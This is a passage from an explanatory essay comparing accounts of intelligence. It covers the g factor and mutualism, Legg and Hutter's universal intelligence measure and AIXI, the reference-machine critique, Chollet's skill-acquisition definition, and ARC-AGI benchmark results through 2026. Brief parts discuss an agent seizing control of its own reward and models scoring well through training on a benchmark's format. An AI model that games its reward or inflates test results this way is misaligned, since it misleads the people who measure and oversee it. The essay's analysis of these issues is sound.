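A factor model describes a table of correlations, and very different causes can produce the same table. Bartholomew, Allerhand and Deary, in *Measuring mental capacity* (2013), worked out how to fit Thomson's model to real test scores and concluded that it was statistically indistinguishable from Spearman's. Testing more people or adding more tests of the same sort won't distinguish the two models, so researchers need evidence about what happens when an ability changes.

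One way to test these explanations is to follow people over time. Rogier Kievit and colleagues tested 785 people aged 14 to 25 on vocabulary and on reasoning with patterns of shapes, then tested 566 of them again about a year and a half later (*Mutualistic Coupling Between Vocabulary and Reasoning Supports Cognitive Development During Late Adolescence and Early Adulthood*, 2017). If both abilities merely reflect g, people's initial vocabulary should not predict how much their reasoning improves. Cattell's investment theory implies that reasoning influences vocabulary, whereas mutualism implies that each influences the other. The influence ran in both directions, and mutualism fitted the changes best. Kievit, Hofman and Nation found the same in 227 children aged 6 to 8 (*Mutualistic Coupling Between Vocabulary and Reasoning in Young Children*, 2019).

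This is the best direct evidence for mutualism, though none of these studies tested whether changing one ability changes the other. Good schools or attentive parents could give children both a large vocabulary now and better reasoning later. The results also cover only two of many abilities, and they are compatible with a g that grows stronger as abilities help each other.

Training studies, which do change an ability, are less encouraging. Melby-Lervåg, Redick and Hulme (2016) combined 145 comparisons from experiments on training working memory, the ability to hold information in mind while using it. Practice made people better at similar memory tasks but did not convincingly improve their reasoning compared with control groups that had also done a demanding activity. This is awkward for process overlap theory, because improving executive processes should raise scores on many tests, unless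 the practice taught people tricks for the memory tasks without improving those processes. Mutualism implies only a modest benefit. At the strength used in the simulation, a lasting gain in one ability would eventually raise each of the others by a sixth as much, so a few weeks of training could easily produce no detectable effect.

Researchers have drawn opposite conclusions from the effects of brain damage. Kovacs and Conway argue that if people used one general ability for both vocabulary and mental rotation, an injury could not harm one and spare the other, yet some injuries do. Protzko and Colom (2021), in *Testing the structure of human cognitive ability*, use the same kind of evidence against the alternatives to g. If abilities relied on overlapping processes or supported one another, they would expect damage to a small area of the cortex to impair other abilities too, but it causes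 local deficits. They consider these local deficits consistent with a hierarchy in which the injury affects a specific ability below g. A defender of mutualism can reply that abilities may help one another grow in childhood without needing that help in adulthood.

Brain damage can also lower general performance, not only specific abilities. *Multivariate lesion behavior mapping of general cognitive ability* (2020) used a group of patients in Iowa to map where damage has this effect. The map predicted the general ability of 101 new stroke patients with a correlation of 0.42, and the findings suggested that working memory is a key mechanism. Some places in the brain therefore matter more than others for performance across many tests, as predicted both by process overlap theory and by the view that g is located in particular brain networks.

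Genetic studies show that the correlations between cognitive abilities have a partly biological basis, but they leave open whether that basis is one thing. De la Fuente and colleagues (2021) analysed DNA and the results of seven cognitive tests from participants in UK Biobank, a large British health study. A single genetic factor accounted for an average of 58 per cent of the genetic influence on the tests. This result fits g, but it also fits mutualism and Thomson's theory. Under mutualism, a gene that raises the limit of one ability would indirectly raise the others. In Thomson's theory, a gene that affects one element would affect every test that uses it.

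### A natural kind, an index or a family of traits

The dispute is also about whether g is what philosophers call a natural kind, a category whose members belong together because of how the world is, whatever people find convenient. Gold is the standard example. Every piece consists of atoms with 79 protons, which explains its other properties. If g is a natural kind, scientists should eventually be able to find what it consists of. Jensen suggested the speed of mental operations. So far no candidate explains enough of the differences in g. The condition of the brain's white matter, which Kovacs and Conway cite as a promising candidate, accounts for about 10 per cent of them.

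They regard g as an index. High socioeconomic status doesn't cause a high income, since income is one of its components. In the same way, they argue, a high g doesn't cause people to do well on tests. Thomson similarly compared g to "an index of the cost of living", which combines prices but doesn't cause them, though he admitted that g might still be useful and influential in people's lives.

Broad batteries of different tests give almost the same g, which is an obvious objection to calling it an index, since people choose what goes into an index. Kovacs and Conway accept that finding but don't think it makes g a cause. Different baskets of goods also give similar measures of inflation when most prices rise together. Prices may rise together because a government has printed too much money, which is a common cause like Spearman's g, or because more expensive fuel raises the cost of transporting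 everything else, which is closer to mutualism. Calling g an index is therefore compatible with either explanation, and is mainly a warning against treating the number itself as the explanation.

The philosopher Richard Boyd developed a looser idea of a natural kind for categories such as biological species. On his account, a kind can be a cluster of properties that tend to occur together because of some mechanism, even if its members share no single essence. If mutualism is right, human intelligence is a kind of this sort. The correlations between abilities would not be accidental, but a mind that developed differently might have the same abilities in other combinations.

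If intelligence is only a family of traits, by contrast, some questions about it have no single answer, such as whether people became more intelligent over the twentieth century. Test scores rose during that time, a trend known as the Flynn effect, but the gains were uneven. Kovacs and Conway report gains of up to 15 IQ points per generation on tests of fluid reasoning, but only 2 or 3 points in half a century on tests such as vocabulary and mental arithmetic. On the family view, asking whether people became more intelligent is like asking whether a country became more athletic when its runners improved much more than its swimmers. Some defenders of g argue instead that the gains were in specific abilities and left g unchanged.

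## Intelligence as reaching goals in many environments

A score on g compares a person with other people, so it has no meaning for a machine tested on its own. In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) wanted a measure that would apply equally to a person, a dog or a program. They started from informal definitions by psychologists and AI researchers, about 70 according to *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (Legg and Veness, 2011). Most of these definitions describe an individual who can succeed or fail in surroundings not fully known in advance. Legg and Hutter concluded that intelligence is an agent's ability to reach its goals across "a wide range of environments".

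This definition does not specify which abilities an agent must use to succeed. Memory, reasoning and planning help people reach their goals, but a machine might rely on capacities that no human has. The score does not depend on whether one ability or many produce the performance, which is the main question for psychologists.

### The formula

Legg and Hutter describe all behaviour as a series of turns in which an agent chooses an action and the environment returns an observation and a numerical reward. The agent's goal is to collect as much reward as possible. Legg and Hutter use reward because some possible agents could not understand a goal explained in words, just as a trainer has to use treats to show a dog what to do.

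In one of their examples, the agent guesses how many of two coins will land heads each round and wins a dollar if it is right. With fair coins, the best policy is to guess one every time. If the coins are biased, an agent that keeps count will eventually notice and change its guess. With suitable rewards, almost any task can take this form.

The universal intelligence of an agent is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E

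- π is the agent, defined as a rule that gives the probability of each action after any history of observations, rewards and actions.
- μ is an environment, a similar rule for the next observation and reward.
- E is the set of all environments that a computer program could simulate, restricted to those whose total reward never exceeds 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect to collect in that environment.
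- K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it.

A string of a trillion zeros has low Kolmogorov complexity, because a short program can print zeros in a loop. The results of a trillion coin tosses almost certainly have high complexity, because no program much shorter than the list will reproduce them. The term 2^(−K(μ)) is the environment's weight, and each extra bit of complexity halves it.

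There are infinitely many environments, so they cannot all have the same weight. Legg and Hutter give simple ones more weight because they regard a preference for simple explanations as part of intelligence. Someone who sees 2, 4, 6, 8 in an intelligence test is supposed to answer 10, although 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 produces the same four numbers and continues with 58. With this weighting, agents that expect simple rules do well on average. The no-free-lunch theorem also does not apply, because it assumes that all problems have equal weight.

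Intelligent agents can still do badly in a particular case. Suppose a stranger repeatedly points to a $10 note, asks "Yes or no?", and hands it over if the answer is yes. After twelve rounds, any sensible person will keep saying yes. If the stranger intends to shoot anyone who says yes in the thirteenth round, someone who hadn't noticed the pattern might survive, but only by luck. The lethal game also takes longer to describe than the harmless one, so it has less weight.

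### AIXI

Legg and Hutter compared some simple agents to see whether the formula ranks them sensibly. An agent that acts at random scores very low. One that records which action has brought the most reward after each observation scores higher, and an agent that also remembers earlier turns or plans ahead scores higher still. The chess computer Deep Blue scores lower than the agent that only keeps these records, because chess is a single environment with a small weight.

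AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter defined in 2000, gets the highest possible score. At every turn it considers all the computable environments that fit its history, weights them by simplicity, and picks the action with the greatest expected future reward. No agent can score higher, because the formula measures expected reward using those same weights. Legg and Hutter derived the measure from an ordering of agents that Hutter had built around AIXI. AIXI's top score therefore follows from how the measure was built and doesn't support the definition. No computer can run AIXI, and even a rough approximation takes an enormous amount of calculation.

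### Dependence on the reference machine

The length of the shortest program depends on the programming language, and so on the reference machine, the universal Turing machine that runs the program. Any universal machine can imitate any other by using a translating program of fixed length, so changing the machine changes every complexity by at most a constant number of bits. Because these bits are exponents in the formula, a change of 10 bits can multiply or divide a weight by 1,024.

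In a toy case with three environments, a specialist earns the full reward in environment A and nothing in the other two, while a generalist earns half the reward in each.

| Environment | Complexity and weight on machine 1 | Complexity and weight on machine 2 | Specialist's reward | Generalist's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 bits, 1/4 | 5 bits, 1/32 | 1 | 0.5 |
| B | 3 bits, 1/8 | 3 bits, 1/8 | 0 | 0.5 |
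| C | 5 bits, 1/32 | 2 bits, 1/4 | 0 | 0.5 |

On machine 1, the specialist scores 0.25 and the generalist scores 0.5 × (1/4 + 1/8 + 1/32), or about 0.203. On machine 2, the specialist falls to about 0.031 and the generalist stays at 0.203. The ranking reverses even though both agents behave exactly as before and no environment's complexity changes by more than three bits.

In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) proved that such reversals can be almost total, and called the measure "entirely subjective". They used a slightly larger class of environments and discounted future rewards, so that scores lie between 0 and 1. For any computable agent, even one that does nothing, there are reference machines on which it scores arbitrarily close to the maximum. There is also a reference machine on which an AIXI designed for a different machine scores almost 0 while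 the best agents score almost 1.

To prove the claim about computable agents, Leike and Hutter construct an environment for a given agent, such as one that always presses the left button. The environment behaves like the usual weighted mixture of all environments as long as the agent presses left. If the agent ever does anything else, it never receives reward again, an outcome they call hell. They then choose a reference machine that gives this environment most of the weight.

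An AIXI built for that machine will also press left. Suppose the machine gives the threatening environment ten times the weight of the ordinary mixture. The expected reward from any other button is at most 1/11, or about 0.09, because it gives a reward only if the threat is false. Pressing left produces the same observations whether or not the threat is real, so the agent never gets evidence against the threat. AIXI will keep pressing left as long as the expected reward from doing so is above 0.1. AIXI has the maximum score on its own machine. The button-pusher behaves the same way for as long as the discounted rewards matter, so its score is almost as high.

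The choice of machine matters much less when the task is only to predict. Changing the machine shifts the limit on a predictor's total errors by no more than a constant, because the predictor sees the right answer whatever it guessed. An agent sees only the results of the actions it takes, so it may never correct a false belief about the actions it doesn't take.

### Replies to the subjectivity result

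A machine with a threat built into it is plainly contrived, and Legg and Hutter had expected simple, natural machines to rank highly capable agents in much the same way. It is hard, though, to say what makes a machine natural. In 2010, Markus Müller tried to find a preferred set of machines by comparing how short a program each needed to simulate the others, but he proved that the stable distribution he was looking for does not exist.

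Another proposal is to accept only machines that have short translating programs to and from some standard machine. Someone still has to choose the standard, as Leike and Hutter point out. Their figures also suggest that the limit on translation length would have to be very strict to exclude the threatening machine. For a margin of one in a thousand, that machine needs only 10 extra bits to run the ordinary machine's programs. Translating in the other direction takes a fixed number of bits plus the length of the favoured policy, which is tiny for "always press left".

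*Universal Agent Mixtures and the Geometry of Intelligence* (Alexander, Du and colleagues, 2023) studies a different condition, symmetry between reward and punishment, using rewards that can be negative. If an agent is changed to treat rewards as punishments and punishments as rewards, its score should change sign. An agent that does nothing behaves the same after this swap, so its score must equal its own negative, which makes it zero. Symmetry therefore removes the most embarrassing of Leike and Hutter's examples. It still permits many odd rankings, because it requires only that each environment has the same weight as its mirror image, and a machine could give nearly all the weight to one strange pair of environments.

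One can also restrict the environments, since the threat works only if a single mistake can be permanent. Leike and Hutter note that an agent like AIXI eventually acts optimally, whatever its initial weights, in a class of environments where it can always get back to any earlier situation, provided that it looks further and further ahead. But this restriction excludes any world in which an agent can die or break something for good. Adding more exploration to AIXI has a similar drawback, since the agent then tries actions that it expects to be disastrous.

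*Intelligence via ultrafilters* (Alexander, 2019) compares agents without weighting the environments, so it avoids the arbitrary choice of machine. It treats two agents as candidates in an election, in which each environment votes for the agent that earns more reward in it. When there are infinitely many voters, someone has to choose which infinite groups count as a majority. Suitable rules exist, but it is provably impossible to write down a concrete one, except for rules that always follow a single environment's vote.

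Alexander and colleagues also proved that, under weak conditions, any measure that adds up weighted performance across environments is equivalent to performance in a single environment. Roughly, that environment begins with a lottery that picks which of the others the agent will face. Choosing a reference machine amounts to setting the lottery's odds. Legg and Hutter's formula therefore gives "a wide range of environments" an exact meaning only after someone has chosen how much weight each environment gets.

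### Simplicity, reward and resources

Even if everyone agreed on a reference machine, very simple environments would dominate the score. An environment that takes 100 more bits to describe than another has at most about 1/10³⁰ of its weight. Most things people care about, such as running a hospital or bringing up a child, take far longer to describe than a small abstract puzzle. Legg and Hutter accept that humans, whose brains are largely specialised for the human senses, might score no higher than some learning algorithms.

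As a remedy, *Tests of Machine Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) suggests measuring complexity relative to some background knowledge, such as the contents of Wikipedia. An environment that resembles the human world would then need only a short description. But this makes the measure depend on human interests, which it was designed to avoid.

Kolmogorov complexity is also impossible to compute in general. Proving that a program is the shortest would require knowing what every shorter program does, including those that never finish. Legg and Hutter reply that a definition doesn't have to provide a test. Mathematicians define a random sequence as one with no computable regularity, even though no finite set of checks can confirm that a sequence is random. This is a fair defence of the definition, but measuring an actual system's intelligence requires something else.

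The formula also assumes that an agent's goal comes from outside it, as a numerical reward. Legg and Hutter concede that humans produce their own rewards rather than receiving them from the universe, as when someone feels pain after touching a hot stove. But an agent with complete control over its reward could give itself the maximum, which they compare to taking drugs. They leave reward in the environment for convenience. An agent with its own goals could therefore be extremely good at reaching them and still score low if it took no interest in the reward.

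The formula doesn't count the computing power an agent uses. Leike and Hutter observe that a program could come arbitrarily close to AIXI's score by storing AIXI's first moves in a table that covered enough turns. François Chollet's objection that skill is not intelligence applies fully to such a program. Legg and Hutter don't mind how an agent gets its results. They argue that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a person, nobody would call the rat more intelligent than the person for having a smaller brain. They treat efficiency as important but separate from intelligence. The formula does favour agents that learn from few observations, because early mistakes often reduce their reward.

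In 2008, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, published a related account that includes resources. He starts with optimisation power, which measures how small a target an agent hits among the possible outcomes. To calculate it, one ranks the outcomes by the agent's preferences, finds the fraction that are at least as good as the actual one, and counts the halvings needed to reduce the full set to that fraction. A Rubik's cube has about 43 quintillion arrangements, only one of which is solved, so solving it takes about 65 halvings, or 65 bits. Yudkowsky then divides optimisation power by the resources used, and reserves "intelligence" for agents that can optimise efficiently in many domains. His account needs no external reward and applies even to a single outcome. But an observer has to work out what the agent prefers and decide how to count the possible outcomes, and the second decision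 is as open to dispute as the choice of a reference machine.

### From definition to test

In his 1998 C-Test, José Hernández-Orallo measured the complexity of puzzles like those in IQ tests. Test takers must find the next letter in a series such as a, d, g, j (answer m, complexity 9) or a, a, z, c, y, e, x (answer g, complexity 12). To make complexity computable, he used a measure that counts a program's running time as well as its length. Legg and Hutter report that the test gave reasonable results with people. They object that it only tests prediction, while success in the world also requires choosing actions that affect what happens next.

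In 2010, Hernández-Orallo and David Dowe proposed a broader test intended for any agent, whether human, animal, artificial or extraterrestrial. They suggested that an agent acting at random should score zero. Legg and Veness report that in related experiments in 2011, people did no better than a simple learning algorithm when both explored small worlds of three, six or nine states. They suspect that the worlds' random structure suited the algorithm. The result may mean that human intelligence is less general than people suppose, or it may mean that the test left out the kinds of structure people are good at finding.

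Legg and Veness built a test, the Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient, from a programming language with eight commands. They generated programs at random and used each one as an environment. Short programs turn up more often than long ones this way, so they did not have to calculate each environment's complexity. They discarded programs that ran for too long and made reversed rewards as likely as normal ones, which gives a random agent an average score of zero.

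They tested most of their agents on 10,000 programs. After 100,000 turns in each environment, the agents ranked in the order the researchers had expected. The random agent scored lowest, followed by one that only tracked the average reward of each action, then three increasingly sophisticated learning algorithms, and finally an approximation of AIXI. The approximation learned slowly and lost its lead with fewer turns. Its score consistently rose when it had more time to plan.

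The test also gives some idea of what simplicity weighting means in practice. Almost 40 per cent of the generated programs had 10 symbols or fewer, and those with fewer than 5 produced nothing very interesting. Once programs reached about 30 symbols, the researchers could not understand many of the environments.

The ranking stayed the same after several small changes, such as using a different number of symbols or swapping the order of reward and observation in the output. This is modest evidence that the reference machine matters less in practice than in Leike and Hutter's worst cases. However, all the variants used the same basic language, and the agents differed greatly in sophistication. It is not known whether two capable agents with different strengths would keep their order in a very different language.

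### Agents that are part of their world

In the formula, the agent and its environment are separate and only exchange signals, but a real agent runs on hardware that its surroundings can damage or copy. AIXI cannot take this into account because it considers only computable environments, and an environment that contained AIXI would not be computable. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) compares AIXI to a video game player who has no reason to think the game is simulating him.

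The most direct repair is to have the agent predict its own actions as well as its observations. Wyeth and Hutter examined this version, which they call joint AIXI, in an environment that returns whichever bit the agent just chose. They proved that for some sequences of actions, its predictions never settle on this trivial rule. Rescaling the probabilities to always add up to one solves the problem in every deterministic environment. The failure also requires an adversary to choose the actions, and Wyeth and Hutter do not know whether joint AIXI would ever choose them itself.

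Other designs make self-prediction more central. *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment* (2025) describes Self-AIXI, an agent that predicts its own future behaviour instead of searching through every possible plan. Under suitable assumptions, it eventually does as well as AIXI. Researchers have also used a reflective oracle, a hypothetical device that lets an agent reason about worlds containing agents like itself. Wyeth and Hutter think highly of this approach, but it still assumes unlimited computing power.

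*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) combines these ideas in an agent whose hypotheses describe whole universes, including the agent itself. The difference matters most when agents resemble one another. In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two players does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. An agent that treats the two choices as independent will defect, even against an exact copy of itself. Meulemans and colleagues' agent expects its copy to choose as it does, so it cooperates. A preference for simplicity encourages this reasoning, because a universe with two similar agents has a shorter description than one with two different agents.

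Such cases are hard to fit into Legg and Hutter's formula, which scores every agent on the same predefined environments. If each agent plays against a copy of itself, a cooperative agent faces a more cooperative player than a hostile agent does. Their rewards come from different environments, so comparing them doesn't show which agent would do better in the same situation.

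## Intelligence as efficiency in learning new skills

A program that looked up AIXI's moves in a stored table could score almost as high as AIXI on Legg and Hutter's measure, although it would never learn anything. François Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) defines intelligence as efficiency in learning new skills, and by that definition the program has almost none. Chollet argues that developers can give a system as much skill at a task as they like by building in knowledge of the task or supplying unlimited training data. High skill at a task therefore doesn't show that the system could learn anything else.

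Skill is easy to mistake for intelligence because in people the two go together. Nobody is born knowing chess, so someone who plays it well must have learned it, and could have learned many other things in the same way. A chess program, however, may owe its skill to its programmers. Chollet thinks that in such cases the intelligence was theirs, and the program is only a product of it. He gives the same answer to the complaint that critics stop counting a task as a sign of intelligence as soon as a machine can do it. In his view, a machine shows intelligence only by learning a broad range of new tasks, so its skill at chess was never a sign of intelligence.

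François Chollet defines intelligence as skill-acquisition efficiency, the rate at which a learner turns its experience and its priors (what it knows at the start) into skill at tasks that involve uncertainty and adaptation.

### Priors, experience and difficulty

In simplified form, Chollet's formula is

intelligence = average, over all tasks in the scope, of value × skill × GD / (P + E)

- The scope is the set of tasks on which one compares systems, and the value of a task is how much skill at it matters. Both are subjective choices. Chollet chooses tasks that matter to humans, because he doubts that anyone can measure intelligence on an absolute scale, as Legg and Hutter hoped to.
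- Skill is the level of performance that counts as solving the task.
- P stands for priors, the share of the solution that the system already contains before training.
- E stands for experience, the relevant information in the training data that is new to the system at each step, added up over all the steps.
- GD is generalisation difficulty, the share of the solution that is still missing if one has the untrained system and the simplest program that fits the training examples.

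The full version also averages over the courses of training a system might go through. Chollet defines P, E and GD using Kolmogorov complexity, so nobody can calculate them exactly.

Generalisation difficulty is the least familiar of these quantities. Suppose a learner must label points on a line as true or false, and sees that −0.75 is false and 0.15 is true. One of the shortest rules that fit is "positive numbers are true", which fails if −0.1 also turns out to be true. A longer program that stores both examples and copies the label of the nearest one would get −0.1 right. Chollet concludes that the simplest account of past data can prepare a learner poorly for new situations, whereas Legg and Hutter's weighting favours agents that expect simple rules.

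Suppose two learners reach the same score on a task, one from 10 examples and the other from 10,000. Both start with a fifth of the solution, and the task's generalisation difficulty is 0.5 for both. Each example contains 8 per cent of the solution. The quick learner absorbs all the information in each example, so its experience is 10 × 0.08 = 0.8. The slow learner absorbs so little that much of the same information is still new to it in the next example and counts again. If the new information in each example averages 4 per cent of the solution, the slow learner's experience is 10,000 × 0.04 = 400. A third program also needs 10 examples, but its developer built in nine-tenths of the solution. At most a tenth remains to be found, so its generalisation difficulty cannot exceed 0.1.

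| Learner | Examples | P | E | GD | GD / (P + E) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick | 10 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Slow | 10,000 | 0.2 | 400 | 0.5 | about 0.001 |
| Prepared | 10 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Anyone who counted only examples would rank the quick learner and the prepared program as equals.

Oddly, the formula gives a system a lower intelligence score if it gains knowledge of the tasks in the scope, even if it can still learn everything it could before. A system that contained every solution would score zero. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a critique written as a dialogue, accepts that efficient learning is a manifestation of intelligence but doubts that the everyday notion reduces to it. Chollet wanted a definition that would direct research towards flexible systems, and he does not claim that his is the only true one.

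### The grid puzzles

Measuring a system's priors is impractical, so Chollet recommended comparing only systems with similar priors, on tasks that neither they nor their developers have seen. His paper introduced such a test, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now called ARC-AGI-1. Each of its 1,000 puzzles shows a few pairs of coloured grids (3.3 on average) in which a hidden rule turns one grid into the other. The rule might be to complete a symmetrical pattern, or to move a red object until it touches a blue one. The test taker has three attempts to produce the output for a new grid, and only an exact answer counts.

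The puzzles are meant to require only Core Knowledge, which some developmental psychologists believe humans have from birth. It includes the assumptions that objects hold together and persist and that some objects pursue goals, as well as a sense of small numbers and basic geometry. Chollet left out language and learned symbols, including arrows.

*ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026), from the organisation that Chollet co-founded to run the tests, describes later progress on ARC-AGI-1. The winner of a 2020 competition solved about 20 per cent of the private puzzles by searching through combinations of hand-written operations. Language models grew much larger over the following years but hardly improved on the test. Scores rose once systems began to adapt during the test, either by adjusting their parameters on each puzzle's examples, which reached 53.5 per cent in 2024, or by reasoning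 at length before answering, as OpenAI's o1 and o3 models did. This was a success for Chollet's approach, since more training data had improved performance on most other benchmarks but not on this one.

ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, kept the format but required several steps of reasoning. People took about 300 seconds per puzzle, compared with 30 on the original. The best AI score was about 3 per cent in May 2025. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports that by July 2026 the Anthropic model of that name had scored 90.4 per cent on ARC-AGI-2 and 97.5 per cent on ARC-AGI-1.

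The foundation believes that training on the format explains part of the rise. A developer can have a model invent and solve millions of similar puzzles, check the solutions automatically and train on the successful reasoning. When the foundation tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, the prompt contained only grids of numbers and did not mention ARC, but the model's reasoning referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, which matches ARC's colour code. This suggests that its training data contained a lot of ARC material, whether or not Google meant to target the test.

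Training on the format can produce a high score on the original puzzles. Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) describes a model with 75 million parameters, very few by current standards, which the company trained only on ARC data. After a little over four hours of training and testing on a single chip, it solved about 76 per cent of the public evaluation puzzles in ARC-AGI-1, but only about 17 per cent in ARC-AGI-2. Its designers had built the two-dimensional structure of the grids into it, much like the prepared program in the table. In 2019 Chollet had hoped that a human-level solver would be able to learn a wide range of human tasks from a few demonstrations, though he called this highly speculative. Cognizant's model is evidence that a system can score well without that ability.

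### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 replaced the puzzles with games that come without instructions. Each turn, the player sees a 64 by 64 grid of coloured cells and chooses one of a few actions, such as pressing a key or clicking on a cell. Later levels combine what the player learned on earlier ones. To make sure two games were different enough, the designers checked whether a program less than half as long as two separate solutions combined could solve both. They also made the private games harder than the 25 public ones, with mostly different rules, so that practice on the public games would help less.

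The foundation scores each level by dividing the number of actions a typical successful person needed by the number the AI needed, then squaring the result. An AI that needs 100 actions where the person needed 10 gets (10/100)² = 1 per cent for that level. One that solved every level with twice as many actions as the person would score only 25 per cent, so an AI can get a low score despite solving many levels. Humans can solve every game in the sense that at least two of the ten people who tried each one completed it, because the foundation kept only those games. The human standard for each level comes from the people who finished it, so it is somewhat higher than an average person's performance.

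At the launch in March 2026, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5 per cent. Alberto's *OpenAI GPT-5.6* reports that the record was still only 1.5 per cent before OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.8 per cent. Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2 per cent in July, and GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7 per cent in September. Astra also scored 99.9 per cent under different conditions, but a dispute about harnesses leaves it unclear whether that score is comparable.

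### The harness dispute

A harness is the software that shows a model each new screen of the game, passes the model's moves back and determines how much of its earlier work the model can see. In July, OpenAI objected to the official harness in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol scored 38.3 per cent instead of 7.8 with one setting that kept its reasoning between moves and another that summarised old material instead of cutting it off.

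According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet replied that he rejected any harness designed for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format, but accepted general settings available to every customer. Companies would then use different settings, which he thought acceptable as long as they reported the settings and the cost. The foundation had good reason to reject tailored harnesses, because with one built by researchers at Duke University, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0 to 97.1 per cent on a version of one game but stayed at 0 on another.

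The foundation now reports results from both its Standard harness and the Provider Adapter. The Standard harness is the same for every company, and a model running on it keeps only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter preserves the model's hidden reasoning and summarises long conversations.

| Model | Standard harness | With reasoning preserved |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | 38.3% (OpenAI's own test) |
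| Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |

TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* pointed out that many reports compared Astra's 99.9 per cent on the adapter with Sol's 7.8 per cent on the Standard harness. It also noted that Astra scored 96.7 per cent on the adapter with its reasoning effort set to none, far above its best result on the Standard harness at maximum effort. Remembering earlier work evidently helped Astra more than thinking longer about each move.

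People can remember what they were thinking a move ago, so the adapter seems closer to the conditions the human testers played under. The Standard harness also tests whether a model can write adequate notes for itself, a useful skill but not quite the same as learning a game quickly. But the Standard harness remains the better way to compare models from different companies, and ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* also argues that a future AGI should be able to solve the games under that harness's conditions.

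The same analysis reports that Astra did better than ARC Prize had predicted. ARC Prize had chosen the number of actions to represent efficient learning, and had expected that even an AI that could finish the games would need many more actions than people. On the adapter at maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human standard on 96 per cent of levels, and about half as many per level on average.

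ARC Prize still does not call Astra AGI. It said at the launch that a perfect score would not prove AGI, because the games have a narrow format, fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of the real world. It does regard Astra as a sudden, large advance and meaningful progress towards generalisation.

### What the action count leaves out

The count starts when the game starts, so the score excludes a person's years of earlier experience and whatever Astra learned from an enormous quantity of text and further training. In Chollet's formula, the test measures part of E and leaves out P, so it cannot distinguish the quick learner in the table from the prepared program.

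Chollet addressed this in 2019 by requiring similar priors. He wrote that researchers should not use such a test on systems with more built-in knowledge than humans have, which seems to exclude every large language model. The foundation argues that the extra knowledge is irrelevant because the games contain no words, cultural symbols or copies of existing games. Irrelevant knowledge also hardly affects P in the formula, so this argument holds if the games are unlike anything in the training data. Outsiders cannot check this because companies don't publish that data.

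Indirect evidence suggests that part of the progress on ARC-AGI-3 is specific to its format. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* describes Witness, a private set of interactive puzzle games made by Guanghan Ning. Claude Opus 5 improved much less over its predecessor, Opus 4.8, on Witness than on ARC-AGI-3. Opus 5 stated the hidden rules of one conventional puzzle before making a move, but scored below Opus 4.8 on a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning thinks this pattern fits training on similar games, though his test can't show how Anthropic trained the model. ARC Prize attributes the improvement to better logical reasoning. Both explanations could be true, since practice on many puzzle games might improve reasoning mostly about puzzle games.

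Another worry is that the games favour human visual and spatial perception. *DiG-bench* (2026) describes five games that imitate the logic of public ARC-AGI-3 games but use short strings of text instead of grids. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had scored 0.4 per cent on the private ARC-AGI-3 games, completed every level of all five, averaging 29 steps per level against 47 for humans. The two results are not directly comparable, because the public games are easier than the private ones and some of their spatial logic could not be put into text. They still suggest that much of the models' early difficulty was with visual and spatial reasoning rather than with learning new rules. The foundation had argued against this explanation because Opus 4.6 could play well from the same screens with Duke's harness. But that harness let the model process its record of the game with Python code, which might have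 made up for weak spatial reasoning.

Chollet would accept that the games favour human assumptions. He argues that all intelligence is relative to a range of tasks, and that the range relevant to humans is the only one we can assess at present. A machine that learned text games faster than people but visual games more slowly would therefore have no overall rank until someone decided how to weight the two kinds of game.

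Measured efficiency also depends on which resource is counted. The foundation calls it an "opinionated decision" to let the number of actions stand for data, time, computing power and risk. This measure does not count thinking or simulated moves. In a separate set-up with a code interpreter, Astra wrote models of the games and search programs to plan its moves. The comparison with people reverses if efficiency is measured in money. Astra's best run cost $18,817, or about $340 for each of the 55 games, whereas ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 per game attempted and another $5 if they finished it. Case and Danger's *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* describes a much cheaper program, without a neural network, that solved 13.33 per cent of the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles for $0.000035 each. Chollet's paper mentions efficiency in computation,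 time, energy and risk as possible additions to his formula, but does not say how to trade one off against another.

### Chollet's current position

Chollet used to be much more dismissive of language models. Afifi-Sabet (2026), in *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet*, reprints his old podcast remark that OpenAI had "basically set back progress to AGI by five to 10 years". The *ARC-AGI-3* paper, which names him as benchmark designer, credits the newer reasoning models with some fluid intelligence, but maintains that they reason well only in fields that their training covered thoroughly and where a program can check the answers, a limit that human reasoning does not have. Astra's results came five months after that version of the paper. Chollet reviewed ARC Prize's analysis of them before publication, including the decision not to call Astra AGI.

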